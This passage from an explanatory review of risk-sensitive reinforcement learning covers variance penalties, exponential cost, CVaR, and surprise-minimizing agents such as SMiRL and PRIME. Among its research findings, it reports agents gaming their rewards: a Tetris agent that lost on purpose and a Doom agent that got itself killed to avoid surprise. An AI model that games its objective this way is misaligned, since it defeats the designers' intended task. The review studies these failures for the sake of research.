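Variance penalties have also worked as intended. Jain, Patil and colleagues (2021), in *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, trained agents to cross four connected rooms to a goal worth 50. One patch of floor gave random rewards with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 8, while the rest of the floor always gave 0. Agents with a variance penalty learned to go around the patch. Compared with agents trained without the penalty, their total reward varied much less and had about the same mean.

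Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, got a similar result on a grid with a noisy region in the middle. A moderate penalty cut the variance from about 3,000 to 500, while the mean stayed about the same.

In these worlds, an agent could avoid the noisy region with little loss of reward, because the region offered no extra reward on average and a delay of one step reduced the value of the goal by only 1%. The objective itself does not limit how much mean return an agent can give up, but the researchers guarded against large losses when they chose their settings. Jain and colleagues chose the settings with the highest mean and used variance to break ties. For their main comparisons, Panda and colleagues chose the penalty that reduced variance most without lowering the mean return by more than 5%.

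Panda and colleagues also simulated a production line for superconducting wire, using a model fitted to 58,240 sensor measurements. The goal was a high and steady critical current, the most current the wire can carry without resistance.

| Penalty | Mean current | Standard deviation late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 339.7 A | 55.4 A |
| 0.01 | 318.3 A | 14.1 A |
| 0.1 | 322.6 A | 9.6 A |
| 1 | 329.3 A | 21.3 A |

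The paper highlights the penalty of 0.01, which reduced the standard deviation by 74% and the mean by 6.3%. A penalty of 0.1 did better on both measures. At a penalty of 1, the controller made nearly the same adjustment whatever it observed, so it was close to a passive policy, and the current became less steady again. A larger penalty can backfire partly because the method uses fluctuations in the agent's estimates of future reward as a substitute for the variance of the total reward.

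The penalty reduced mean reward more in simulated robots. In Jain and colleagues' tests on three walking and running tasks, it reduced the variance by 24% to 93% and the mean by 12% to 16%. *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and Whiteson, 2021) penalizes the variance of the reward per step. This variance is easier to optimize and puts an upper bound on the variance of the total reward. On a hopping task, the variance of the total reward fell by 71% and the mean by only 3%. On three other tasks, the mean fell by 44% to 55%.

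Zhang and colleagues scored each robot by its mean reward minus its variance. One four-legged robot lost 53% of its mean reward, but its score improved by 96%, almost exactly the percentage by which its variance fell. Variance is measured in squared units of reward, so it can far outweigh the mean. In Jain and colleagues' walking task, for example, the unpenalized robot had a mean of about 3,000 and a variance of about 1.2 million. With a penalty weight of 1, doubling the mean would improve the score only as much as cutting the variance by about 0.25%.

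*Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) instead evaluates its agents by how often they reach a goal. Its method weights parts of the predicted reward distribution differently so that unreliable predictions influence learning less. On two maze tasks, the method had a higher success rate than either a mean-variance penalty or the ordinary expected reward.

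## Do other risk-sensitive criteria avoid the problem?

A variance penalty can make an agent refuse a free lottery ticket because squaring treats a large gain like a large loss. The most common alternatives, the exponential cost and conditional value at risk, are monotone, so an agent that uses either one never strictly prefers to refuse the ticket. But both can still favor doing nothing over an action that is good on average.

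### The exponential cost

The exponential cost applies an exponential to the total cost C before averaging:

J = (1/θ) log E[exp(θC)]

Here log is the natural logarithm, and θ is a positive number that sets how strongly the agent avoids risk. The exponential curve gets steeper as it rises, so one very high cost raises the average more than several moderate costs with the same sum. Taking the logarithm and dividing by θ converts the result back into units of cost.

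For small θ, we can expand the exponential as 1 + θC + θ²C²/2 + … and then expand the logarithm in the same way. This gives

J = E[C] + (θ/2)·Var(C) + (θ²/6)·E[(C − E[C])³] + …

The first two terms are a mean-variance objective with a penalty of θ/2 on the variance. The third measures lopsidedness, and is positive when the rare outcomes are very high costs and negative when they are large gains. *Risk-sensitive control for a class of diffusions with jumps* (2019) notes that the full expansion involves every moment of the cost.

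A reward W is a negative cost, so its value is −(1/θ) log E[exp(−θW)]. The ticket from the previous section pays 100 with probability 0.1. With θ = 0.02, the ticket is worth −50 × log(0.9 + 0.1 × e⁻²), or about 4.5, so the agent accepts it. The mean and variance terms alone would give 10 − 9 = 1. The third term adds 4.8 because the ticket's rare outcome is a gain, and the remaining terms subtract about 1.3. The ticket is still worth about 2.6 with θ = 0.04, which puts the same weight on variance as the penalty that gave the ticket a value of −8.

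The criterion is monotone for every positive θ. Raising W in some cases lowers exp(−θW) in those cases and leaves it unchanged in the others, so the average falls and the value rises. But making a prize larger soon adds very little value. With θ = 0.02, a 10% chance of winning is worth no more than about 5.3, however large the prize.

The sign of θ is easy to get wrong. A designer who maximizes (1/θ) log E[exp(θW)] with a positive θ gets a risk-seeking agent, which would pay up to 24.7 for the ticket.

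### From decisions to controllers

Ronald Howard and James Matheson applied the exponential criterion to sequences of decisions in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972). They maximized the certain equivalent, the guaranteed reward that an agent would accept in place of an uncertain one. For the free ticket, this is the 4.5 calculated above. They assumed constant risk sensitivity, under which adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds the same amount to the certain equivalent. The agent's later choices therefore don't depend on what it has already won.

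An exponential cost makes dynamic programming possible again because the exponential of a sum is a product, so past costs multiply the score of every remaining option by the same factor. The course notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* give the procedure. In each state, the designer finds the action with the lowest value of exp(θ × immediate cost) times the expected score of the next state. The variance-averse agent in the previous section planned to refuse a second reward if it had already received the first, but an agent with an exponential cost always collects both.

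Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, put the quadratic costs of control engineering inside the exponential. With an ordinary quadratic cost, the best controller for a linear process is linear and makes the same corrections however strong the noise is. Jacobson's controller is also linear, but its corrections depend on the noise. Whittle (1981), in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, extended this work and showed that a controller can estimate the state with a version of the Kalman filter, the standard method for combining noisy measurements.

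In an example from Stanford's lecture slides *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator*, raising θ from 0 to 1.25 cut the standard deviation of the cost by 8% and raised the mean by 5%. Raising θ further to 2 cut the standard deviation by only another 2% and raised the mean by about 15%.

### When every option costs infinity

Setting θ too high can make the criterion useless. Suppose the cost is x², where x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. To average exp(θx²), we multiply it by the bell curve's density, which is proportional to exp(−x²/2), and integrate. The product is exp(−(½ − θ)x²), so the integral is finite only if θ is below 0.5. In that case

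J = −(1/(2θ)) log(1 − 2θ)

J is 1.12 at θ = 0.1, 2.01 at θ = 0.4 and 3.99 at θ = 0.49. At θ = 0.5 or above, the exponential grows at least as fast as the bell curve shrinks, so J is infinite.

In the paper-machine example, each new deviation from the set point includes a shock with variance 1 that no controller can remove. If the cost is the squared deviation and θ is 0.5, J is therefore infinite for every controller. The minimum-variance law, with an output variance of 1, ties with no control at all, which has a variance of 8.58. A passive policy counts as optimal only because every policy has the same J.

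Control theorists, following Whittle, call this neurotic breakdown. *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (2021) says it occurs when a large θ makes the problem infeasible, and also defines the opposite case, euphoric breakdown, in which the optimal cost is minus infinity. Neurotic breakdown cannot happen if the total cost is bounded above. Otherwise, a designer must first find the safe range of θ, which depends on the noise. If x has variance v, the limit on θ is 1/(2v), so doubling the standard deviation cuts the largest usable θ to a quarter.

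### An adversary who changes the odds

Minimizing the exponential cost is equivalent to guarding against an error in the model. Let p be the outcome distribution that the model predicts for a policy. An imaginary adversary may replace it with any other distribution q, but pays a price proportional to the KL divergence of q from p. The adversary's best net result equals the exponential cost:

(1/θ) log E_p[exp(θC)] = max over q of { E_q[C] − (1/θ) KL(q‖p) }

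To prove this, let q* be p with each probability multiplied by exp(θC) and then rescaled so that the total is 1. Substituting q* into the definition of KL divergence gives

E_q[C] − (1/θ) KL(q‖p) = J − (1/θ) KL(q‖q*)

The quantity subtracted in the last term is never negative, so the adversary cannot do better than J, and it achieves J by choosing q = q*.

When the agent holds the lottery ticket and θ = 0.02, the adversary cuts the chance of winning from 10% to 1.5%. The ticket's mean falls to 1.5, and adding the adversary's penalty of 3.0 for changing the odds gives the same 4.5 as before. No change to the odds can give a free ticket a negative mean, which also explains why the agent accepts it.

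The adversary also explains neurotic breakdown. In the example with cost x², the adversary can widen the bell curve to variance v, which raises the mean cost to v but incurs a penalty of (v − 1 − log v)/(2θ). At θ = 0.5, the mean cost minus the penalty is 1 + log v, which grows without limit as v increases.

Jacobson had already shown that the exponential controllers match the solutions of certain two-player games. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed the connection for decision makers who doubt their own models. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004), the decision maker fears that the data come from a distorted version of the model, and the KL divergence limits the distortion. In *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, Hansen and Miao (2018) identify a KL penalty as the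 basis of the link between risk-sensitive and robust control. A designer may therefore choose a high θ either because losses are especially harmful or because the model's probabilities are unreliable.

### The worst tenth of cases

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean outcome in the worst fraction α of cases. If α is 10%, an agent that maximizes CVaR ignores the best 90% of its outcomes. If α is 100%, CVaR is the mean of all outcomes.

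Jeong and Hong (2026) note in *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* that CVaR with its sign reversed is a coherent risk measure, which makes it monotone. Coherence also makes CVaR scale with the unit of reward, so an agent that accepts a gamble measured in dollars also accepts it measured in cents, unlike an agent with a fixed variance penalty.

But CVaR can stay the same when an outcome improves. The free ticket pays nothing in 90% of cases, so the worst 10% of cases all pay nothing and the CVaR is 0. Declining also scores 0, so the agent is indifferent. If claiming the ticket cost one cent, the agent would decline it even if the prize were a million. A designer can break the tie by including the mean in the objective. With equal weights on the mean and the CVaR, the ticket scores 5.

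CVaR also involves an adversary, one that can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α without penalty. At α = 10%, the limit is a factor of ten, more than enough to raise the probability of losing from 0.9 to 1.

Optimizing the CVaR of the total reward can again produce plans that the agent later has a reason to abandon. Designers often deal with this by letting the agent observe how much reward it has collected so far.

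### Blindness to success

Even when the best CVaR policy is a good one, an agent may fail to learn it. The standard training method runs a batch of episodes and keeps only the worst fraction α. It then makes the actions in those episodes less likely, in proportion to how far each episode's return falls below the highest return in that group. If the episodes in the group all have the same return, every difference is zero and the policy stops changing.

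*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) calls this "blindness to success" and demonstrates it in a maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. The short path passes through a zone where a guard is present 20% of the time and, when present, takes an average of 32 points. A longer path avoids the guard and has the best CVaR at 5%. During training, the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of those episodes was among the worst 5%, so the agent learned nothing from them. In most batches, all of the worst episodes reached neither the goal nor the guard and scored −32.

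Larger batches don't help. Suppose the lowest fraction β of returns are all equal, and β is greater than α. Greenberg and colleagues proved that the probability of escaping within n training steps, with N episodes in each batch, is at most

n·exp(−2N(β − α)²)

With β = 25%, α = 5% and 400 episodes per batch, a million steps give less than one chance in ten million.

Their remedy, CeSoR, starts training with α at 100%, so that good episodes count, and gradually lowers it to the target. It also makes difficult conditions, such as the guard appearing, more common during training. In the maze, the agent still ignored successful episodes without the gradual schedule, and it learned the short path without the added difficult conditions. In a driving simulation, CeSoR reduced the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the baselines.

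In a test of computer servers, the standard CVaR method learned a passive policy that always kept eight servers running. CeSoR normally ran five and added more when demand peaked. But CeSoR requires some control over the training conditions, which a designer may not have outside a simulator.

### Training without that control

Later methods removed this requirement. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) keep every episode but count each return only up to a cap. They proved that maximizing the average capped return gives the best CVaR policy if the cap equals that policy's α-quantile, the highest return among its worst fraction α of episodes. Since nobody knows this value in advance, the algorithm estimates it as it learns.

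Return capping was tested in a betting game in which the agent starts with 16 tokens and wins each of six bets with probability 0.8. The target was the CVaR at 20%, which is the average result in the worst fifth of games. Standard training converged to betting almost nothing, with a CVaR near zero. This is too cautious even for that target, because an agent that stakes an eighth of its tokens each time has a CVaR of about 1.2 tokens. Return capping found a better policy than standard training.

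Mead and colleagues also made the guarded maze harder by removing the 32-point limit on step penalties. With the limit, wandering forever had a better 5% CVaR than taking the short path. In the harder maze, standard training didn't reach the goal in any of six runs, while return capping found the long path in all six. The results depended on the lowest cap the algorithm allowed. When this minimum was high, the agent often settled on the short path, so for the comparison Mead and colleagues set it just above the score for doing nothing.

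*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds a second training signal based on the quantiles that make up the tail. The agent can learn these quantiles from all its episodes, including good ones. In a similar maze, standard training failed and return capping didn't find the safe path in every run, but the new method quickly settled on it. Luo and Delage have not proved that the quantile part of their method converges from an arbitrary starting point.

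Jeong and Hong's method, from November 2026, is for problems where the only decision is when to stop, such as when to exercise a financial option. In one test with 20 assets, exercising immediately guaranteed a payoff of 10. In three of ten runs, standard training produced an agent that exercised almost immediately. Its average 20% CVaR was 32.2, compared with 42.0 for the new method. The new method also starts at α = 100%, and calculates what each possible stopping time would have paid. It can do this because the agent's decision doesn't affect the asset prices. The method had the highest average CVaR in all 24 option tests, but its lead over Luo and Delage's method was sometimes negligible, as in one test where the averages were 89.378 and 89.375.

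These methods find policies with a higher CVaR, but they don't change what CVaR measures, so at α = 10% a perfectly trained agent is still indifferent to the free ticket.

### Caution or fault?

Suppose an action earns 10 with probability 0.99 and loses 50 with probability 0.01. Its mean is 9.4. With θ = 0.2, its certain equivalent is

−5 × log(0.99 × e⁻² + 0.01 × e¹⁰) ≈ −27

so the agent does nothing, even though its criterion is monotone. The table compares this action with the free ticket. Doing nothing scores 0 under every criterion.

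| Criterion | Free ticket | Action with a 1% chance of losing 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 9.4 |
| Mean minus 0.02 × variance | −8 | 8.7 |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | −80 | 5.8 |
| Exponential, θ = 0.02 | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| Exponential, θ = 0.2 | 0.5 | −27 |
| CVaR at 10% | 0 | 4 |
| CVaR at 5% | 0 | −2 |

Both variance penalties lead the agent to refuse the ticket and take the risky action, while the exponential cost with θ = 0.2 does the reverse.

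A criterion that refuses the ticket is faulty, because taking the ticket never leaves the agent worse off than refusing it. Even an extreme dislike of losses can't justify turning it down. The risky action, however, can leave the agent 50 worse off. If a loss of 50 means bankruptcy or a patient's death, the designer may want the agent to decline that action.

A monotone criterion can still be far more cautious than its designer intended. A certain equivalent of −27 means that the agent would accept a guaranteed loss of 26 to avoid an action that earns 10 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 50 in the other. In terms of the adversary, the agent behaves as if the probability of the loss were 99.94% instead of 1%. If the 50 is an ordinary sum of money and the model is reliable, θ is too high. The agent would take the action at any θ below about 0.08.

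An agent may also do nothing because its training failed. The agent in the betting game refused to bet, although betting an eighth of its tokens would have scored higher on the CVaR it was supposed to maximize. Because betting can lose tokens, this failure can look like caution. To tell a training failure from caution that the criterion rewards, a designer has to compare the learned policy with other policies under the same criterion.

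## What do learning agents do when rewarded for unsurprising states?

A variance penalty and CVaR both start from a reward that the designer supplies. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019), short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning", removed that reward and rewarded agents only for avoiding surprise. The idea comes from the free energy principle, a theory in neuroscience about how living things keep themselves within a narrow range of states. Some of these agents learned to play Tetris almost perfectly, but in calmer worlds, agents with the same reward stood still.

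### From surprise to reward

After each step, SMiRL adds the new state to a record of the states the agent has visited in the current episode, then fits a probability distribution to the whole record. The reward for the next state is its log probability under this distribution, which is the negative of its surprise. SMiRL clears the record when the episode ends.

The Tetris board in the experiments has 4 columns and 10 rows. For each of its 40 cells, the density is the fraction of boards so far in which that cell was full. If a cell has been empty 90% of the time, leaving it empty adds ln 0.9 = −0.11 to the reward and filling it adds ln 0.1 = −2.30. The reward for a board is the sum over all 40 cells.

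The same board can therefore earn different rewards at different times, depending on what came before, so the policy observes the density's parameters and the number of steps so far, as well as the state. This makes the reward a fixed function of what the policy observes, which means standard learning algorithms apply. The agent can also plan for how its actions will change the density. In an example from Berseth and colleagues, a robot in changeable weather builds a shelter. Building it takes the robot through unfamiliar states, but after the robot has spent enough time indoors, the density assigns a high probability to the inside of the shelter.

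The average surprise over the states a policy visits is the cross-entropy between the distribution of those states and the fitted density, so it is never lower than the entropy of the states. Suppose an agent spends half its time in each of two states, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the density gives these states probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average surprise is 1.74 bits. Once the density matches the true frequencies, the average surprise falls to 1 bit. An agent that reduces its average surprise therefore lowers an upper bound on the entropy of its states, and the bound is closer to the entropy when the density fits better.

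Cross-entropy penalized the room that was always hot because the designer had fixed the reference distribution in advance. SMiRL's reference distribution is the agent's own history, so a hot room would score well once the agent had spent enough time in it. The reward for simulated robots shows this clearly. The density is a separate bell curve for each joint rotation and velocity, and the reward is

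−Σᵢ [log σᵢ + (sᵢ − μᵢ)²/(2σᵢ²)]

where sᵢ is the current reading and μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation so far in the episode. Each reading counts only by its distance from its own average. A robot that lies motionless on the floor can score as well as one that stands motionless, so the formula itself gives no reason to stand.

### Tetris, cliffs and treadmills

In Tetris, new blocks keep arriving, and a careless player stacks them into increasingly varied piles. Completing a row removes it and brings back a board that the density already rates as likely. After 3,000 epochs, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly and never lost, matching an agent trained on the game's own reward. Berseth and colleagues also trained two kinds of novelty-seeking agent, rewarded for states that their models predict badly. These agents built increasingly varied piles, and their scores got worse.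 In the shooting game Doom, SMiRL learned to dodge fireballs.

A simulated humanoid faced three tests of balance: sliding toward the edge of a cliff, standing on a pedestal while random forces and flying boxes hit it, and staying on a treadmill that moved backwards at 1 metre per second. SMiRL reduced falls in all three. At the cliff, the robot braced against the ground and stopped at the edge. Going over would have sent it through many irregular poses, so falling was both bad and surprising.

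On the treadmill, the robot jumped forward to stay on longer, but it did not learn to walk well until the researchers added a novelty bonus. The bonus also helped in the haunted house task, where enemies chase the agent, which can escape to a safe room through doors whose positions change every episode. With SMiRL alone, the agent didn't explore enough to reach the room. When it also got a bonus for visiting rarely seen locations, it learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early in the episode for much less later. The two rewards can work together because the bonus measures novelty over all of training, while SMiRL measures surprise within one episode.

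The successes in Tetris and Doom also depended on removing an easier way to avoid surprise. At first, the Tetris agent quickly stacked its pieces in a single tower and lost, and the Doom agent got itself killed as soon as possible, which returned it to a familiar starting state. Berseth and colleagues made the Doom agent invulnerable during training. In Tetris, they cleared the board after a loss but let the episode and its record of states continue, so losing no longer ended the surprises. The reward still wasn't based on winning, but the researchers had used their knowledge of the goal to change the training environment.

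### Stable and unstable worlds

Berseth and colleagues call a world unstable if disruptive events raise the entropy of its states even when the agent does nothing purposeful. In a stable world, little happens until the agent carries out a coordinated series of actions. They argue that surprise minimization suits unstable worlds, which they consider closer to real life, and that an agent can trivially reach low entropy in a stable world.

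To measure the difference, they compared the entropy reached by SMiRL, a novelty-seeking agent and a random policy. The relative gap is the sum of the two trained agents' distances in entropy from the random policy.

| Game | Novelty seeker minus random | SMiRL minus random | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom (Defend the Line) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Carnival | 20.4 | −23.1 | −2.7 |
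| River Raid | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

In Tetris, random play produces nearly as much disorder as deliberate novelty-seeking, and the SMiRL agent produces considerably less, so keeping the board orderly takes skill. In Berzerk, random play is almost as orderly as SMiRL's, so the agent learns little by minimizing surprise. Berseth and colleagues expect SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games for this reason.

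The gap is a rough guide because it combines the entropy the novelty seeker adds with the entropy SMiRL removes. In Gravitar, SMiRL removed more than twice as much entropy as in Tetris, but the gap is positive because the novelty seeker added more than SMiRL removed. In River Raid, SMiRL failed by its own standard because it ended with higher entropy than the random policy.

Even a large negative gap shows only that there is disorder to remove, not that removing it achieves what the designer wanted. Tetris is unstable by this measure, but the agent playing it learned to lose on purpose until the researchers changed the rules for ending an episode.

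### The dark room and the door

An agent that can choose its surroundings has a simpler option than bringing order to them. Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, analyze worlds made up of states such as rooms, where the agent sees only observations and each observation can come from just one room. If S is the room and O the observation, then

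H(O) = (average of H(O|S) over the rooms visited) + H(S)

An agent can make the second term zero by never leaving a room, and it minimizes the first term by choosing the room whose appearance varies least. An agent that minimizes the objective exactly therefore stays in what the paper calls a dark room.

An agent that maximizes H(O) gets stuck too. It spends time in each room in proportion to 2^h, where h is the room's entropy in bits. If a dark room has 0 bits and a room of flashing lights has 10, the agent spends 99.9% of its time in the room with the lights. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the example of an agent that keeps watching static on a screen.

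When Fickinger and colleagues put SMiRL agents in mazes with both kinds of room, the agents stayed in the dark rooms or turned to face a wall. In their own method, adversarial surprise, two policies take turns controlling the same body. The Control policy earns roughly SMiRL's reward. The Explore policy earns the negative of the reward from Control's next turn, so it looks for situations that are hard for Control to recover from.

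One experiment had a dark room and a noisy room joined by a door whose position changed each episode. The agent started in the noisy room with the door open. Control acted for 32 steps, then Explore for 32, then Control for another 32. Control first learned to find the door and go into the dark room, which SMiRL can also learn by itself. Explore then learned to go back to the noisy room and move as far from the door as possible, so that Control didn't have time to return to the dark room. In response, Control learned to lock the agent inside the dark room during its first turn.

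Shutting the door was thus a defense against the other policy. An agent without an opponent has much less reason to learn to shut the door, because walking into the dark room is enough. SMiRL agents can still learn to change their surroundings when the disorder reaches them. In a similar room with a switch that stopped the lights from changing, SMiRL agents pressed it about as often as adversarial surprise agents did, whereas a novelty-seeking agent never learned to.

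Fickinger and colleagues prove that their game makes the agent explore the whole world, meaning it gets within T steps of every state. The proof assumes that the agent can reach a dark room from anywhere in exactly T steps. Control then always ends its turn in a dark room, so Explore can only vary which dark room that is.

Adversarial surprise outscored four other methods, including SMiRL, on three of four Atari games, though the comparison used only the best three of six runs for each method. SMiRL did best on Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road. In the other games, the SMiRL agent hid from enemies.

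### Choosing a direction automatically

Surprise-seeking and surprise-avoiding agents fail in different environments, so a designer might let the agent choose between the two goals. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) built an agent that either seeks or avoids surprise for a whole episode. A separate algorithm picks the goal, favouring whichever one moves entropy further, up or down, from that of a random agent. For example, if entropy is 10 under random play, 6 when the agent avoids surprise and 12 when it seeks surprise, the changes are 40% and 20%, so the algorithm favours avoiding surprise.

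The adaptive agent was tested in a maze where nothing else moves and in a field of randomly moving butterflies, where the task is to catch them. The surprise minimizer stood still in the maze but caught butterflies, because each capture leaves one fewer object moving at random. The surprise maximizer reached the maze's exit but avoided the butterflies. The adaptive agent chose to maximize surprise in the maze and to minimize it in a large field, where it caught more than half the butterflies.

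In a small field, however, the agent chose to seek surprise and avoided the butterflies. The researchers then varied the number of butterflies in the large field. When there were very few, the agent minimized surprise and caught almost all of them. When there were very many, even a random agent caught a lot, so avoiding butterflies changed the entropy more than catching them did, and the adaptive agent avoided them. At intermediate densities, it switched back and forth. The task was the same throughout, but the agent chose whether to seek or minimize surprise by which could change the entropy more, and in the crowded field this led it to do the opposite of what the task required.

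Results for surprise minimizers also vary between studies of the same game. The surprise minimizer scored zero in Hugessen and colleagues' version of Atari Freeway, but the surprise minimizer SMiRL was the best method in Fickinger and colleagues' tests on Freeway. The two groups processed the images and selected runs differently, so the behaviour may depend on such details. Berseth and colleagues had warned that the choice of what the agent observes strongly affects what it learns to do.

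Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, replace the switch with a single reward, called PRIME. It separates surprise that the agent can learn to predict from surprise that will always remain:

reward = information gain − λ × (unavoidable uncertainty about the next state)

Suppose λ is 0.5. If a door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked and its state never changes, trying it gives the agent 1 bit of information with no unavoidable uncertainty, so the reward is 1. Watching a screen that shows a new coin toss every second gives a reward of −0.5 once the agent knows the coin is fair. After the agent has learned everything it can, only the penalty remains, so the agent behaves like a surprise minimizer.

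In the maze, PRIME reached the exit in 79% of episodes at its best, compared with 1% for SMiRL. By the end of training, its rate had fallen to 4% because it had nothing left to learn about the maze. Furutanpey and Dustdar expected this decline and suggest saving the agent at its peak, then training it further on a task reward. PRIME also caught 3.47 butterflies per episode, compared with 2.71 for SMiRL and 2.29 for a random agent. Random network distillation, an older novelty-seeking method, caught 3.26 and reached the maze's exit in every episode at its peak.

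Maximizing the entropy of visited states doesn't guarantee exploration either. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives a three-state example in which every optimal policy goes to an uninformative random state and stays there.

### Predictable steps instead of familiar states

Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, had a more practical aim. People and other robots need to anticipate what a robot will do next. Their predictability-aware agents keep the task reward and maximize

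expected reward − k × entropy rate

The entropy rate is the long-run average uncertainty about the next state, given the states so far. SMiRL instead penalizes the entropy of the states visited, ignoring their order. The paper illustrates the difference with two states, A and B. The agent always moves from B to A, and it moves from A to B except for a tiny probability of staying in A. If that probability is 0.001, the entropy rate is about 0.006 bits per step, but the state entropy is almost 1 bit because the agent spends about half its time in each state. SMiRL would therefore keep penalizing this behavior even though the next state is almost always predictable.

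The long-run entropy rate is never higher than the state entropy, because knowing the current state never increases the average uncertainty about the next one. An agent that sits in a dark room where nothing changes minimizes both, so without the task reward, doing nothing would be optimal here too.

The entropy rate is easier to optimize than the outcome entropy of the good regulator theorem, under which the best action in one case depends on what the agent does in others. Jarne Ornia and colleagues charge each action for the entropy of the next state, given the current state and that action. This charge doesn't depend on the rest of the policy, so the agent can treat it like any other cost. It leaves out randomness in the agent's own choices, so its average, S(π), is at most the true entropy rate, R(π). For a deterministic policy the two are equal. If a deterministic policy π* minimizes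 S, then for every other policy π

R(π*) = S(π*) ≤ S(π) ≤ R(π)

so π* also minimizes the true entropy rate.

An agent usually has to estimate this penalty from the errors of a model it learns along the way. For continuous states, the penalty is the logarithm of the error's variance, which falls without limit as the error approaches zero. Cutting a typical error from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the penalty as much as cutting it from 10 to 1. In nearly deterministic worlds, the estimates became hugely negative, so the researchers found it more stable to penalize the variance itself.

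In two small tasks, the penalty led agents to behave as a designer would want. In one, agents could press a switch to turn off a moving obstacle, for slightly less reward. The predictability-aware agents consistently pressed the switch and then crossed freely. In the other, a patch of slippery floor could spin the agent around. The predictability-aware agents learned to take the dry path, while agents without the penalty did not learn to avoid the slippery floor.

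A related method penalizes unpredictable actions instead of unpredictable states. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) maximizes reward while minimizing the number of bits needed to describe an agent's actions to someone who already knows the states. The aim is to find simple policies that still work when the environment changes slightly. A policy that always takes the same action needs no bits, so only the reward gives the agent a reason to vary its actions.

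### What happens to reward as k grows

Jarne Ornia and colleagues trained simulated walking and running robots with several values of k. The table gives the average reward when each robot always takes its policy's mean action.

| k | Two-legged walker | Four-legged ant | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,145 | 3,014 | 5,192 |
| 0.05 | 3,414 | 3,185 | 5,116 |
| 0.1 | 2,279 | 2,634 | 5,342 |
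| 0.25 | 1,794 | 1,612 | 5,687 |
| 0.5 | 1,212 | 1,218 | 4,463 |

The smallest penalty reduced reward little or not at all, and the half-cheetah did best at a penalty of 0.25. At 0.5, the walker and the ant lost about 60% of their reward and the half-cheetah lost 14%. Rewards varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of roughly 1,000 to 1,700, so the small gains may be due to chance, but the large losses follow a steady trend.

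The ant's reward per step fell from 3.7 to 1.2, while its episodes grew longer, from an average of 808 steps to 986 out of a possible 1,000, so falling over doesn't explain the lost reward. The standard version of this task gives 1 point per step just for staying upright, so at the highest penalty the ant earned little more than it would have by standing still.

With a different learning algorithm, the ant's average reward rose from 5,236 to 6,173 when k increased from 0.5 to 1, while a one-legged hopper's fell from 2,645 to 1,557. Those tests didn't include k = 0, so they don't show how the penalty affected reward compared with having no penalty.

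In a driving simulation, cars on a highway slowed down and stopped overtaking. At k = 1, their episodes lasted 21% longer than without the penalty and their total reward rose by 11%, although they earned less per step because the task rewards speed. In a roundabout, the most predictable cars sped up instead. The roundabout was the main source of uncertainty, and driving fast got them through it sooner. Their average reward was 18, compared with about 29 for cars with a milder penalty.

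## Why would a surprise-minimizing animal leave a dark room?

SMiRL's reward comes from the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed to explain how living things stay alive. A fish survives only in water, and a person only within a narrow range of body temperatures, so each has to keep returning to a few of the many states it could be in. In *The free-energy principle*, Friston (2010) points out that a fish that often left the water would have high entropy. Since entropy is average surprise, he concludes that organisms must keep the long-term average surprise of their sensations low.

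An animal can't usually calculate this surprise, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. Friston (2010), in *Some free-energy puzzles resolved*, argues that it can calculate an upper limit instead, called free energy:

free energy = surprise + KL divergence of the animal's guess about the cause from the best possible guess

Suppose an animal hears a rustle that its model gives a probability of 1/8, so the surprise is 3 bits. If its guess about the source has a divergence of 0.5 bits, the free energy is 3.5 bits. The animal can lower this to 3 bits by improving its guess, but to go lower it has to act so that it hears something more probable. Friston uses this one quantity to explain both perception and action, and calls the combination active inference. Predictive processing is a closely related family of theories in which the brain works to minimize its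 prediction errors.

### The objection and the first reply

If animals act only to avoid surprise, they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate this objection in a dialogue, *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem*. Thornton, an information theorist, argues that if surprise depends only on how often each sensation occurs, the dark room is always the best choice, and the theory predicts very stupid behavior. He adds that if surprise depends on how the animal interprets its sensations, and any interpretation is allowed, the problem disappears but the theory becomes true by definition.

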